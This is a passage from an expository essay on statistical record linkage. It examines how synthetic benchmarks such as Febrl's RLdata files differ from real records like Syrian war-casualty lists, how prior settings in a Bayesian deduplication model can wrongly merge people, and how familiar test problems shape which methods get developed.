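| Disagrees | log₂(0.05/0.99) = −4.3 | log₂(0.10/0.98) = −3.3 |

Two records that agree on both fields have a weight of 12.1, and two with the same surname but different years have a weight of 3.3. Each point doubles the odds of a match, so a weight of 12.1 multiplies them by about 4,300. If only one pair in 1,000 is a match to begin with, a pair that agrees on both fields still has only an 81 per cent chance of being a match, and a pair that agrees on surname alone has about a 1 per cent chance. The method links pairs above an upper threshold, rejects those below a lower one, and leaves the rest for a person to check.

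Errors in a file affect the result mainly through m, the share of true matches in which a field agrees. If surnames agreed in only 70 per cent of true matches instead of 95, a disagreement would lower a pair's score by 1.7 points instead of 4.3.

Linkage methods can go wrong in two ways, by missing true matches and by linking different people. Let TP be the number of true matches that a method links, FN the number it misses, and FP the number of pairs it links wrongly. The false negative rate (FNR) and false discovery rate (FDR) are

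FNR = FN / (TP + FN) and FDR = FP / (TP + FP).

Computer scientists more often report recall, which is 1 − FNR, and precision, which is 1 − FDR. They combine the two in the F1 score, 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall).

Sariyar and Borg (2010), in *The RecordLinkage Package*, give examples with RLdata500, whose 500 records form 500 × 499 / 2 = 124,750 pairs. To save time they used blocking, which discards unlikely pairs before the comparison, and kept only the 1,221 pairs that agreed on first name or on full date of birth. This lost one of the file's 50 duplicates. A simple weighting method then found 46 of the remaining 49 and made no false links, so among the pairs kept the FNR was 6 per cent and the FDR zero. An ordinary clustering algorithm found all 49 but added 13 false links, an FDR of 21 per cent. It still classified 98.9 per cent of the pairs correctly because nearly all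 of them were obvious non-matches, so the share of pairs classified correctly is almost useless for judging linkage.

### How Febrl makes a duplicate

Researchers have good reasons to invent test data. Privacy rules prevent most institutions from publishing names, addresses and dates of birth, and a file without them can't be used to test a program that compares names. Christen (2005), in *Probabilistic Data Generation for Deduplication and Data Linkage*, observed that the test sets in recent papers usually had fewer than 2,000 records and that some researchers relied on confidential data. With invented records, anyone can repeat an experiment, and researchers know whether each pair of records is a true match.

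Christen's own generator was part of Febrl (Freely Extensible Biomedical Record Linkage), an open-source linkage system. It creates original records by drawing each value at random from a table of real frequencies, so that common names come up more often than rare ones. Then it copies some of the originals and alters the copies. It can insert, delete or replace a letter, transpose two letters, split or join words, blank out a field, swap two fields, or substitute another value from a table of real misspellings and variants, such as Gayle for Gail. In one of Christen's examples, the address "wylly place, pine ret vill, taree" becomes "wyllyplace" in one copy and ends in "tared" in another, while a third has the first two parts in reverse order.

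Borg and Sariyar, in *Test data for Record Linkage*, the documentation for the RLdata files, state that they used Febrl 0.3 with German data. They took surnames from the 100 most common and first names from the 100 most popular since 1890. The only first-name frequencies they had were for the top 20 girls' names of 2008, so they extrapolated from those to the rest. Ages follow the German population at the end of 2008. Each record has a first name and a surname, each with an optional second part, and a day, month and year of birth. RLdata500 contains 50 duplicates with random errors, and RLdata10000 contains 1,000.

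The duplicates in the synthetic file are easy to recognise. Karin Horn, born on 4 June 2002, reappears as Karinw Horn with the same birthday, and Gisela Beck, born on 16 April 2003, as Gisoela Beck. Both pairs score 0.59 on the 0-to-1 scale of Sariyar and Borg's weighting method. The next pair on their printed list, at 0.51, is Andrea Weber, born on 20 May 1945, and Andrea Schmidt, born on 20 February 1945. In a real register, these could be the same woman before and after marriage, with the wrong birth month in one record.

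Researchers also use ready-made files from the same generator under the name FEBRL. FEBRL2 has 4,000 originals and 1,000 duplicates, and FEBRL3 has 2,000 originals and 3,000 duplicates, with up to five duplicates per original in both. Binette and Steorts advise against FEBRL1, which they call "quite unrealistic" because it is small and has a maximum cluster size of 1. A cluster is a group of records for one person, so they presumably mean one duplicate per original. (Their catalogue also traces the FEBRL files to a German cancer study, which seems to be a mix-up, since other papers describe them as Febrl's own output.)

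Christen and Pudjijono (2009) describe a later, improved version of the generator in *Accurate Synthetic Generation of Realistic Personal Information*. It added about 350 rules for phonetic misspellings, such as Kontreras for Contreras, and simulated scanning errors, such as Hovvitt for Howitt. It could also create families and make one field depend on another, for example by choosing a first name that suits the person's gender. Version 0.3, the source of RLdata, probably lacks these features.

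### What real record errors look like

After El Salvador's civil war, a United Nations truth commission invited people to report killings, some more than a decade old. Binette and Steorts reproduce five of its 5,395 records. Three concern a José Flores killed in the same municipality in 1981, but they give the date as 29 January, an unspecified day in February, and 20 March. The other two name Julian Andres Ramos Rojas and "Jiliam Rmaos", killed in the same place on 5 August 1986. Scanning software probably garbled the second surname. These two records could describe one man or a father and son, and we cannot tell which from the records alone.

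Relatives who die together are hard to tell apart in lists of war victims. The Syrian lists identify a victim by name, date of death, place of death and gender. Two brothers killed in one attack would differ only in their first names, and some brothers have similar names, such as Hasan and Husayn, which differ by one letter in Arabic script. In RLdata500, two records with the same surname and full date of birth but slightly different first names, such as Karin and Karinw, almost certainly belong to one person. In a casualty list, the same pattern may mean two deaths, so a program that has learned from RLdata500 to ignore such differences would undercount the dead.

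Arabic names also vary in ways that random letter changes do not imitate. They can be spelled many ways in the Latin alphabet. *Leveraging Google Translate for matching Arabic names written in English* (2022) gives at least 14 English spellings of Muhammed, which has one spelling in Arabic, and notes that a single author may use several in the same document. Lists in Arabic script avoid that problem, but *Unique Entity Estimation with Application to the Syrian Conflict* (2017) notes that the full and short forms of one person's name can look very different as text. A program that counts differing letters would treat a missing grandfather's name as a long string of errors, although a reader of Arabic would see the omission as ordinary usage.

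This knowledge can improve results. For *Feature Engineering for Entity Resolution with Arabic Names* (2020), Dalmasso and colleagues worked on the Syrian lists with Murray, whose criticism of RLdata draws on that experience. They designed comparisons around the structure of Arabic names and achieved "meaningful improvements" over classifiers that others had already refined at length. Researchers could not have learned from RLdata, with its 100 German surnames, that such comparisons were needed.

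Some real records are too incomplete to link. The Human Rights Data Analysis Group (HRDAG, 2021), which compiled the Syrian lists, reports that it has to leave out records without key fields because nobody can identify the person. Neither FNR nor FDR accounts for these omissions, because both cover only the records being compared. Gaps are common outside war zones, too. In South Africa's national database of HIV tests, about 85 per cent of records lack a unique identifier, and names and birth dates are often missing or misspelled.

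People sometimes give different details on purpose. Messier, Elliott and Seitz (2025), in *Understanding Housing and Homelessness System Access by Linking Administrative Data*, studied 235,230 profiles from homeless shelters and housing programmes in Calgary, Canada. Staff at the Calgary Homeless Foundation took 326 profiles at random, searched for others that belonged to the same people, and found 775 matches. In 54 per cent of these, the names and dates of birth were identical.

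Messier and colleagues measured the differences in the rest by edit distance, the number of letters or digits that someone would have to insert, delete or replace to turn one entry into the other. Staff judged that differences of three or fewer were mostly typing mistakes, such as Jeoff for Geoff, or short forms, such as Geoff for Geoffrey, and that larger ones appeared to be intentional. The nine most common kinds of difference account for 172 matches, each with a change in only one field. In 45 of these, the change was four letters or more, so if the staff are right, deliberate changes are not rare.

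The staff's judgement is anecdotal, and the search probably missed the people who disguised their identities most thoroughly. For each profile, the staff saw only the ten others with the smallest edit distance. If someone gave an entirely different name and birthday at another shelter, that profile would not have been among the ten.

### Why generated errors are easier

Real files can also be cleaner than synthetic ones in some respects. More than half of the matches in the Calgary data had no differences at all, whereas Febrl makes duplicates by introducing differences. A generator could therefore produce the right average number of errors and still imitate a real file poorly, if it spread small errors over many duplicates when the real file combines exact copies with a few drastic changes.

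Some of RLdata's simplicity comes from the settings used to generate it. Binette and Steorts describe the amount of distortion as very small. The main fields are complete, and nobody has more than two records. The same software, Febrl, could have produced more errors, blank fields and larger clusters, and its FEBRL3 file has larger clusters.

Christen's generator altered each field separately, a limitation he listed in 2005 among the things to improve. When someone moves house, for example, the street name, number, postcode and locality all change at once. Errors in testimony can also occur together. A witness who barely knew the victim may get both the name and the age wrong, while the victim's sister gets both right.

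The Fellegi–Sunter weight normally relies on the same assumption, since it adds up the contributions of the fields. In the example above, 5 per cent of true matches disagree on surname and 10 per cent on year of birth. If these errors are independent, both occur in 0.5 per cent of true matches. But suppose uninformed witnesses raise that figure to 4 per cent. When a true match has both errors, the two fields then contribute −7.6 to its weight instead of the correct −4.6, so the method understates the odds of a match by a factor of eight. That may be enough to reject a pair that agrees on every other field. Tests on a file with independent errors cannot reveal this weakness, because the assumption is true of that file.

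How much the assumption matters depends on how well the fields distinguish people. Binette and Steorts cite a 2019 study in which modelling the dependence improved accuracy when the fields distinguished people poorly, but made little difference when they did so well. RLdata's fields distinguish people well. RLdata10000 has about 50 million pairs of records. If birth dates were spread evenly over 80 years, about 1,700 pairs of different people would share a full date of birth. With 100 equally common surnames, about 17 of those pairs would also share a surname, and with 100 equally common first names, probably none would share all three. Actual frequencies are uneven, which raises these numbers somewhat, but few pairs of different people look like duplicates.

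A date of death is much less distinctive than a date of birth. The Syrian lists cover March 2011 to April 2014, roughly 1,150 days. Even if the killings had been spread evenly over that period, two victims would be about 25 times as likely to share a date of death as two people in this calculation are to share a date of birth. But the killings were not spread evenly, and many victims died on the worst days and in the same places.

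Small clusters also make the task easier. When a person has three or more records, a method's decisions about pairs must be consistent. If record A matches B, and B matches C, then A must match C, even if A and C look different. The usual solution is transitive closure, which puts all records connected by a chain of links into one cluster. One false link can then merge two people who each have many records. The damage is smaller in a file with at most two records per person.

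Of the 326 groups in Calgary, 52 per cent contained at least three profiles. This overstates how common people with three or more profiles are, because someone with six profiles was six times as likely to enter the random sample as someone with one. After a rough correction, about a quarter of the people had three or more, whereas no one in RLdata does.

### Why a result on 500 records does not hold for 100,000

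A method can also do well on a benchmark just because the file is small. The number of matches usually grows in proportion to the number of records, n, but the number of pairs is n(n − 1)/2. A file with ten times as many records therefore has about a hundred times as many pairs, nearly all of them between different people.

Suppose a method finds every true match and makes only one false link per 10,000 non-matching pairs. In each of these files, one tenth of the records are duplicates.

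| Records | True matches | Non-matching pairs | False links | Precision | FDR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 50 | 124,700 | 12 | 80% | 20% |
| 10,000 | 1,000 | 49,994,000 | 4,999 | 17% | 83% |
| 100,000 | 10,000 | 4,999,940,000 | 499,994 | 2% | 98% |

The method and its error rate per pair are the same in every row, but four in five links are correct on 500 records and only one in fifty on 100,000. To keep the FDR at 20 per cent on the largest file, the method could make at most one false link per two million non-matching pairs. *Blocking Methods Applied to Casualty Records from the Syrian Conflict* (2015) deals with about 300,000 death records, which form 45 billion pairs.

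In practice the deterioration is less severe, because blocking removes most of the non-matching pairs and the analyst can raise the threshold for a link. But blocking can discard true matches, as it did with RLdata500, and a higher threshold increases the FNR. A threshold that works well on 500 records is therefore likely to be too low for a large file, even if the record errors are the same.

Some newer synthetic files are larger and have bigger clusters. In *Probabilistic linkage with graphs*, Lauren, White and colleagues (2026) compared eleven ways of grouping linked records, because transitive closure is more likely to merge different people as the population grows. They still used FEBRL3, which they describe as realistic and widely used, but added Historical 50K, with 50,000 records for 5,156 historical figures, and Synthetic 7M, with seven million records and up to 35 duplicates per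 person. They also used 6.9 million real records from the South African HIV database. The best alternatives had up to 66 per cent less linkage error than transitive closure. Such a benefit would be hard to detect on RLdata, where the true clusters have at most two records.

In 2025, Messier and colleagues also reused 4,750 invented people from FEBRL4. They replaced the file's duplicates with new ones, modelling the errors and cluster sizes on the Calgary matches.

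### Real records can also be easy

Replacing invented records with real ones does not guarantee a harder test. In *A Critical Re-evaluation of Benchmark Datasets for (Deep) Learning-Based Matching Algorithms* (Papadakis, Christen and Kirielle, 2023), Christen, who created Febrl, and his two co-authors examined 13 datasets that developers of neural networks for record linkage commonly use. Most combine two real sources, such as product listings from Walmart and Amazon or restaurant entries from the Fodor's and Zagat guides. All 13 consist of record pairs already selected and labelled as matches or non-matches.

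Papadakis and colleagues estimated how hard each dataset is by first checking how well a single score could separate matching pairs of records from non-matching ones. The score is the number of words the two records share, divided by the number of distinct words in both. Two records with five and six words, four of them in common, score 4/(5 + 6 − 4) = 0.57. The researchers tried 99 cut-offs and noted the best F1 score. They repeated this with a similar formula, and both gave an F1 above 0.8 on six of the 13 datasets. They also averaged a set of existing complexity measures, such as how often a pair's nearest neighbour belongs to the opposite group, and eight datasets were easy by that standard.

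They also ran seven advanced methods and a family of simple ones, because these checks do not involve the methods that people want to compare. A simple method learns one measure of similarity and one cut-off from the training data. They then calculated the non-linear boost, which is how far the best advanced method beats the best simple one, and the learning-based margin, which is how far the best method of any kind falls short of a perfect score. If the boost is small, a simple method is good enough, and if the margin is small, there is little left to improve. They required both to exceed 5 points, and preferably 10.

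| Dataset | Best simple F1 | Best advanced F1 | Boost | Margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fodor's–Zagat (restaurants) | 100.0 | 100.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| DBLP–ACM (publications) | 93.5 | 99.2 | 5.7 | 0.8 |
| BeerAdvo–RateBeer (beers) | 87.5 | 84.9 | −2.7 | 12.5 |
| CompanyA–CompanyB (company texts) | 79.9 | 100.0 | 20.1 | 0.0 |
| Walmart–Amazon (products) | 67.8 | 85.0 | 17.2 | 15.0 |
| Amazon–Google (products) | 54.1 | 74.8 | 20.6 | 25.3 |
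| Abt–Buy (products) | 49.2 | 89.3 | 40.1 | 10.7 |

Only four of the 13 datasets passed all the tests: the three product datasets in the table and an artificially damaged copy of Walmart–Amazon. The company texts looked hard on the complexity measures, but ordinary decision trees solved them perfectly. The beer result is less certain than the others because its test set has only 14 matches, so one decision can move the score by several points. The advanced methods date from 2016 to 2021, so newer ones may have narrowed the margins on the four hard datasets.

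The four damaged copies show again that artificial errors may not add the kind of difficulty a tester wants. They were made by moving values at random from their proper fields into the title, which hurts methods that compare one field at a time. But one simple method, which pools all the words in a record, scored 45.27 on Walmart–Amazon both before and after the damage. On the damaged copy of DBLP–ACM, the best advanced method still reached 99.0.

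Papadakis and colleagues suspect that the choice of pairs explains much of why the benchmarks are so easy. Most of the benchmarks have no record of how their makers did the blocking. When the team applied a modern blocking method to DBLP and ACM, 95 per cent of the pairs it returned were true matches, which left a linkage method almost nothing to do. In the benchmark version only 18 per cent are matches, which suggests that it contains many obvious non-matches. For Walmart and Amazon, the new blocking instead lowered the share of matches from 9.4 to 1.8 per cent, and the best F1 score fell from 85.0 to 71.7, although the products came from the same two catalogues.

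## What happens when parameters chosen on a benchmark are used on real data?

For the model that Murray criticised, readers can trace the settings from the benchmark to the real data. *A Unified Framework for De-Duplication and Population Size Estimation* (Tancredi, Steorts and Liseo, 2020) tests many priors on RLdata500, runs the model on RLdata10000, and then applies it to data on people killed in the Syrian province of Raqqa.

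### One model for duplicates and population size

The model estimates K, the number of distinct people in the file, and N, the size of the population they come from, including people who appear in no record. If 500 records describe 450 people, K is 450, while N could be several thousand.

To estimate K, the model has to judge whether two records that differ could still describe one person, and that depends on how common record errors are. Tancredi and colleagues used the hit-and-miss model of Copas and Hilton (1990), in *Record Linkage*. If the true value of a field is x, the record shows the value v with probability

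p(v | x) = (1 − α) δ(v, x) + α θᵥ,

where δ(v, x) is 1 if v equals x and 0 otherwise, and θᵥ is the share of the population with the value v. With probability 1 − α the record is a hit and copies the truth. With probability α it is a miss and shows a value drawn at random from the population, which may be correct by luck. For example, if α is 0.12 and all twelve months are equally common, the record gives the right month of birth with probability 0.88 + 0.12/12 = 0.89. Because a miss ignores the truth, the model considers a date that is one day out no more likely than a date that is two weeks out.

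The error probability α can differ between people and between fields. For person j and a given field, the prior is

log(αⱼ / (1 − αⱼ)) ~ Normal(β, s²), with β ~ Normal(m₀, s₀²).

The left-hand side is the log-odds of an error, and β is its typical level in that field. The setting m₀ is the analyst's best guess at β, and s₀² is the uncertainty of that guess. A large s₀² allows for a field, such as surname, being unreliable in everybody's records. The setting s² controls how much people differ, so a large s² allows for a few people having unusually bad records.

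The fourth setting, g, belongs to the prior for the population size, which is proportional to 1/Nᵍ. A larger g favours smaller populations. The model assumes that each record is equally likely to belong to any of the N people, so two records belong to the same person with probability 1/N. For n records, the expected number of distinct people is

E(K) = N (1 − (1 − 1/N)ⁿ).

With 500 records, a K of 450 corresponds to an N of about 2,330, and a K of 440 to about 1,900, so a 2 per cent error in K becomes an 18 per cent error in N. In *A Hierarchical Bayesian Approach to Record Linkage and Population Size Problems*, Tancredi and Liseo (2011) used two real lists of foreign residents in one Italian census block, one of 34 people and one of 45, to show how sensitive such estimates are. The median estimate of the population is 64 if 24 people are on both lists, and 51 if 30 are.

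### The result on RLdata500

Tancredi and colleagues began by converting first names and surnames with Soundex, a code that keeps a name's first letter and represents the consonants after it by three digits. They treated each of the four characters in a name's code as a separate field. Adding the four digits of the birth year, the month and the day made 14 fields. Soundex removes some of the planted errors (Karin and Karinw both become K650) but also some real differences (the surnames Meier and Meyer both become M600).

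In the main analysis, m₀ was the log-odds of 0.01, s² was 0.5 and s₀² was 0.1. Under this prior, an error probability has a median of 0.01 and a mean of 0.013, and is almost certainly below 0.06. Tancredi and colleagues describe this as a strong belief in low error rates, adopted to stop the model from merging different people. The prior suits this file well, because if each of the 50 duplicates had one wrong field, 50 of the file's 7,000 entries would be wrong, or 0.7 per cent.

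They set g to 1.02, which gives K a prior mean of about 450. That is the true number of people in the file, which an analyst with real data would not know. But the choice made little difference here. As g rose from 1.01 to 2, the prior mean of K fell from 477 to 4, while the posterior mean stayed at 446.5 or 446.6.

The results were good, with a posterior mean for K of 446.6, an FNR of 0.015 and an FDR of 0.080. On average, the model missed fewer than one of the 50 true matches and made four or five false links. The 95 per cent interval for K, from 443 to 449, just excluded the true value.

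The benchmark can test the model's linkage but not its estimate of the population size, N. The posterior mean of N was 2,209, but the file's invented people do not come from a population of a fixed size, so there is no true value to compare it with.

### How a different prior loses two thirds of the people

Tancredi and colleagues then repeated the analysis with three values each of m₀, s² and s₀² (27 priors for the errors) and with six values of g. Two of these runs differ only in how they divide a total variance of 0.6 between s² and s₀².

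| | s² = 0.5, s₀² = 0.1 | s² = 0.1, s₀² = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Prior median of an error probability | 0.010 | 0.010 |
| Posterior mean of K (truth: 450) | 446.6 | 149.2 |
| Posterior mean of N | 2,209 | 156 |
| FNR | 0.015 | 0.032 |
| FDR | 0.080 | 0.939 |

With the second prior, the model merged 450 people into about 149, and roughly 15 of every 16 links were wrong. The false negative rate (FNR) stayed low because the real duplicates usually ended up in the same cluster, along with other people's records. An analyst who checked only for missed matches would not have noticed the problem.

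The problem would not have been obvious from the prior either. For any single person and field, the two priors are identical, with the same median, mean and upper limit. They differ only in how closely different people's error rates are related. The correlation between two people's log-odds is s₀²/(s² + s₀²), which is 0.17 under the first prior and 0.83 under the second.

At g = 1.02, K fell below 200 in 15 of the 27 settings. It was at most 152 in those 15 and at least 436 in the other 12. The same 15 settings also failed at every other value of g. The next table shows K, followed by the FDR, for the nine settings with s² = 0.5.

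| Typical error probability (from m₀) | s₀² = 0.1 | s₀² = 0.5 | s₀² = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 452.7; 0.003 | 448.4; 0.058 | 139.0; 0.947 |
| 0.010 | 446.6; 0.080 | 145.1; 0.942 | 120.9; 0.956 |
| 0.020 | 439.9; 0.188 | 132.3; 0.949 | 116.8; 0.958 |

Every setting worked with s₀² = 0.1, and every setting failed with s₀² = 1. With s₀² = 0.5, the outcome depended on m₀. Changing s² to 0.1 or 1 didn't change any of these outcomes.

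The rows of the published table give typical error probabilities of 0.001, 0.010 and 0.020, but its caption gives 0.01, 0.1 and 0.2. The row labels are probably correct, because the row marked 0.010 matches the results of the main analysis, which used 0.01.

### Why a looser prior merges different people

When the assumed error rate α is high, almost any difference between two records can be attributed to error. Under the hit-and-miss model, each field multiplies the odds that two records belong to one person by (1 − α)²/θ + 2α − α² if the records agree and by 2α − α² if they disagree, where θ is the share of the population with the agreed value.

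Two strangers can plausibly agree on seven of the 14 fields, since nearly everyone shares the first two digits of the birth year and the Soundex digits have few possible values. If 30 per cent of the population has each of the shared values, comparing the strangers' records lowers the odds of a match by a factor of about 200 million when α is 0.01, but nearly doubles them when α is 0.3. A true duplicate with a single wrong field would raise the odds about 100,000-fold at α = 0.01, so the model easily separates the two cases when the error rate is low.

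s₀² matters so much more than s² because of the structure of the prior. Raising the typical error probability in a field from 0.01 to 0.3 requires moving β by 3.75. When s₀² is 0.5, the prior density at the new value is about a million times lower than at the centre, but this penalty applies only once per field, however many people are in the file, because they all share β. When s₀² is 0.1, such a move is practically impossible. The model could still raise the error rates of individuals, but with s² = 0.5 the millionfold penalty would apply separately to each person.

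A low value of N has a similar effect, because the prior probability that two records match is 1/N. When Tancredi and colleagues fixed N at 250 and kept the error prior of the main analysis, K fell to 227 and the FDR rose to 0.89. With N fixed at 2,500, K was 447. In the earlier model of Tancredi and Liseo, the error parameters had uniform priors, but large clusters were impossible because each record could match at most one other. The newer model allows clusters of any size and relies on a tight prior to keep them small.

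There is also a theoretical reason why such a model needs outside information. Johndrow, Lum and Dunson (2017), in *Theoretical Limits of Record Linkage and Microclustering*, imagined N people at equal distances along a line of length ℓ. Each record shows its person's position plus random noise with standard deviation σ, and the analyst assigns it to the nearest person. The probability of a correct assignment is

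2Φ(ℓ / (2Nσ)) − 1,

where Φ is the cumulative curve of the normal distribution. On a line 10,000 times as long as σ, the analyst is almost always right with 500 people, right 38 per cent of the time with 10,000, and right 4 per cent of the time with 100,000. This assumes that the analyst already knows every true position and the noise level. More fields help, because they give people more ways to differ, but common values limit what they can add. Johndrow and colleagues estimate that someone who linked two complete and error-free lists of the US population by first and last name alone would get about 28 per cent of the links right.

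Tancredi and colleagues cite this work to justify their informative prior, which is needed when the records alone cannot distinguish people. But a badly chosen prior can then do more damage on a difficult file than on RLdata. More reassuringly, Johndrow and colleagues found in simulations that the estimate of population size was sometimes accurate even when the linkage was poor. The estimate was not accurate in the failed runs on RLdata500, where N fell to between about 110 and 160.

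The sampler, as well as the prior, may have contributed to some of the failures. In their reply to critics, Tancredi and colleagues report that convergence on RLdata500 was a problem and that some settings needed more than 10,000 iterations. A run stuck among large clusters could also produce the sharp gap between the good and bad values of K. Even so, a user who ran the same program with those settings would have got the same wrong answer.

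### From RLdata10000 to Raqqa

Before applying the model to data from Syria, Tancredi and colleagues tested it on RLdata10000, divided into ten blocks of 1,000 records. The posterior for K covered the true value in nine blocks. In all but one block, the median FNR was below 0.07 and the median FDR below 0.15. Murray noticed that in the four blocks with the highest error rates, the estimates of K were too low and the posterior was narrow, indicating little uncertainty.

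They state that they used "the same hyperparameters" (settings of the prior) for Raqqa, but they report two versions of them.

| | Typical error probability | s² | s₀² | Central 95% of the prior for an error probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Main text | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.001 | 0.8% to 1.2% |
| Caption of the results plot | 0.001 | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.02% to 0.5% |

The two ranges in the last column, calculated from the settings, do not overlap. The caption seems more likely to be right, because Tancredi and colleagues attribute one difference between their Syrian results to a larger estimate of record error in one of the analyses, and under the main text's version that estimate could hardly have varied. Both versions give low error rates a high prior probability.

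The Syrian records came from the Violations Documentation Center (VDC) and the Syrian Center for Statistics and Research (CSR). Both organisations' lists had also contributed to a count for the United Nations human rights office, published as *Updated Statistical Analysis of Documentation of Killings in the Syrian Arab Republic*. Price, Gohdes and Ball (2014) had five reviewers compare records from five sources and arrived at 191,369 documented killings across the country up to April 2014. That figure corresponds to K. N would also include killings that no group had recorded, and Price and colleagues believed there were many.

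Tancredi and colleagues used publicly available records of killings in Raqqa up to March 2017. They removed VDC records of victims without a full name, which left 1,694 records from VDC and 1,003 from CSR. Their N therefore covers only victims whose names somebody could have recorded. The VDC list already had English versions of the names. They used software to transliterate the Arabic names on the CSR list, and they acknowledge that this added noise. They then applied the English version of Soundex to the names on both lists and added the year, month and day of death, giving 11 fields in total.

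An assumed error rate of one in a hundred entries, or one in a thousand, looks too low for such lists. *Unique Entity Estimation with Application to the Syrian Conflict* reproduces three VDC records of a woman killed in Homs in October 2011. Two give the date as 23 October but describe the place differently. The third gives 25 October, another place and no surname. Experts judged that all three refer to the same woman. A model with a very low assumed error rate would tend to count such a victim more than once.

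The fields could also cause the opposite mistake, treating two people as one. Hasan and Husayn both become H250 in Soundex, so two brothers with those names who died on the same day would agree on all 11 fields, and no choice of prior could separate them. Tancredi and colleagues note that most attacks killed whole families.

### Four estimates from the same settings

They analysed the lists in several ways and obtained four very different estimates of N. They kept the prior settings the same each time, but varied which lists they used and which kinds of duplicate the model allowed. The values of K below are sums of the average numbers of clusters they report.

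| Analysis | Records | K | Posterior mean of N |
|---|---|---|---|
| VDC alone | 1,694 | 1,636 | 24,832 |
| CSR alone | 1,003 | 958 | 11,116 |
| Both lists, duplicates within and between them | 2,697 | 2,116 | 5,350 |
| Both lists, duplicates between them only | 2,697 | 2,265 | 7,507 |

The estimates from single lists depend on very few records. In the VDC list, the model found only about 58 more records than people. The model assumes that duplicates result from random draws from the population, so fewer duplicates lead to a larger population estimate. If half of those apparent duplicates were really records of relatives, the estimate of N would roughly double, to about 50,000. An organisation that carefully removes duplicates would also raise the estimate, and Price and colleagues report that these groups continued to verify and cross-check their records. Tancredi and colleagues consider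 the estimates from the combined lists more reliable.

The fourth estimate seems to use a formula meant for lists with internal duplicates, although Tancredi and colleagues describe that analysis as equivalent to taking two random samples, neither of which contains anyone twice. The usual estimate for two such samples is the product of their sizes divided by the number of people in both. For the Italian census block, with 25 matches, this gives 34 × 45 / 25 = 61, close to the posterior median of 62 in the 2011 paper. For Raqqa, the model found about 431.5 matches, so the estimate should be near 1,694 × 1,003 / 431.5, or about 3,940. The published figure is 7,507, which is what the earlier formula for E(K) gives when 2,697 records contain 2,265 people. If that formula was used by mistake, the corrected estimate would be lower than the 5,350 from the third analysis, not higher.

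All four estimates also rely on random sampling, but lists of war deaths are not random samples. Both organisations are more likely to record a killing that many people know about, which produces more matches than chance would and makes the estimate of N too small. Sadinle, in *Discussion of "A Unified Framework for De-Duplication and Population Size Estimation"*, called the model's assumptions about sampling "too stringent to be practically useful". Christian Robert, who had defended the Pima data, wrote in his comment on Tancredi and colleagues that the choice of prior often strongly influences estimates of population size, and that the models should be formally compared because the four results conflicted. Tancredi and colleagues had warned that other assumptions might give different estimates, and they offered theirs as a starting point.

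### Murray's objection and the reply

Murray objected to carrying settings over from RLdata. He also pointed out that performance on RLdata500 varied greatly with the settings, and he recommended at least some sensitivity analysis for the Syrian data.

He was also concerned about estimating everything in one model. Estimating N requires assuming random sampling, but that assumption is irrelevant to whether two records match. In a joint model it still affects the matches through the prior for K, so it can lead to wrong links if it is false. An analyst could avoid this by linking the records first and then estimating N, carrying the uncertainty about the links into that estimate. Tancredi and colleagues replied that a badly calibrated prior for the links would still do harm if the two steps were separate. That is true, but separating them would at least stop the sampling assumptions from influencing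 the links.

They replied that the RLdata files still have merit as benchmarks because good alternatives are hard to find. They called sharing real data crucial and were pleased that two other groups had used their small Italian census dataset as a benchmark. The Syrian lists had given them a rare chance to work with a partly public source, and they had wanted to demonstrate the method rather than write an applied study of the conflict. They also considered their sensitivity analysis more informative than comparisons with methods that rest on different assumptions.

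These points justify testing the model on RLdata, but they don't explain why settings chosen on RLdata should suit the Raqqa data. The original hit-and-miss work offered another way to choose them. Copas and Hilton fitted their models to pairs of records known to be correct matches, and applied them to British immigration statistics. Tancredi and colleagues agreed that labelled pairs could improve the prior for record errors, but had reservations about labelling by hand.

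Tancredi and colleagues' sensitivity analysis supports Murray's concern, because it shows that an apparently minor change to the prior can ruin the results even on an easy file. Researchers can see which settings failed on RLdata500 because the true answer is known, but nobody knows the true answer for Raqqa. Tancredi and colleagues also published no similar table for the Raqqa data.

The worst failure does not seem to have occurred in the Raqqa analysis. Most clusters in the combined analysis contained one or two records and very few contained more than three, whereas the failed runs on RLdata500 averaged more than three records per person. Smaller errors are still possible, and they could change the estimate of N substantially. If the model missed 100 true matches in the combined lists, the formula for E(K) implies that the estimate should have been about 4,400 instead of 5,350. If it made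 100 false matches, the estimate should have been about 6,700. A prior that sets the rate of errors in the records too low makes missed matches more likely, while coarse name codes and the deaths of whole families make false matches more likely. Without results under other priors or a check of the links, the size and direction of the error in the Raqqa estimate cannot be known.

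## How do familiar test problems shape which methods are developed?

Tancredi and colleagues carried settings from a benchmark to real data within a single paper. A whole field can do something similar over many years without anyone deciding to. A researcher tries a new method on the familiar data. She refines and publishes it if it scores well, but usually drops it if it scores badly, and nobody else hears of it. Other researchers then modify the published methods and test their versions on the same data. When someone turns one of these methods into software, the default settings are likely to be the ones that worked in the papers, and many users keep them.

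Hooker (1995), in *Testing Heuristics*, described this as evolution in research on search algorithms for problems such as scheduling. Theory rarely predicts which of these algorithms will be fastest, so researchers have to compare them by experiment. He argued that these comparisons select test problems as well as algorithms. A new test problem usually first appears in a paper announcing a new algorithm, and that paper would not have been published unless the algorithm did well on most of its problems. The standard collection therefore fills up with problems that existing algorithms can solve.

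That collection then determines which new algorithms survive. As Hooker puts it, "The tail wags the dog as problems begin to design algorithms." Suppose the standard scheduling problems all resemble airline timetables, and someone invents an algorithm that is slow on timetables but twice as fast as its rivals on hospital rosters. After testing it on the standard problems, the inventor will probably conclude that it failed.

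Benchmarks also shape default settings, even those meant to be general-purpose. Hooker considered whether developers could make comparisons fairer by supplying a plain version of each program with general-purpose settings. He doubted it, because no developer would see a reason to choose settings that do badly on the accepted benchmarks.

Hooker stressed that none of this requires dishonesty. He offered no measurements, and rejected methods are hard to study because they leave few traces. Falkenauer (1998) agreed that concentrating on one set of benchmark problems can easily produce papers of limited practical use.

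Hooker's remedy was the controlled experiment, in which researchers change one thing at a time to find out why an algorithm works. His example was the satisfiability problem, which asks whether some choice of true and false values makes every statement in a list true. Many programs for it guess the value of one variable, simplify the list, and guess again. Hooker and a co-author compared programs that differed only in their rule for picking the next variable. One theory was that good rules make the remaining problem as likely as possible to have a solution, and another was that they make it as simple as possible. The experiments contradicted the first theory and agreed with the second. Other people's programs were faster, so the study had contributed nothing by the field's usual standards.

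### Optimisers that drift to the centre

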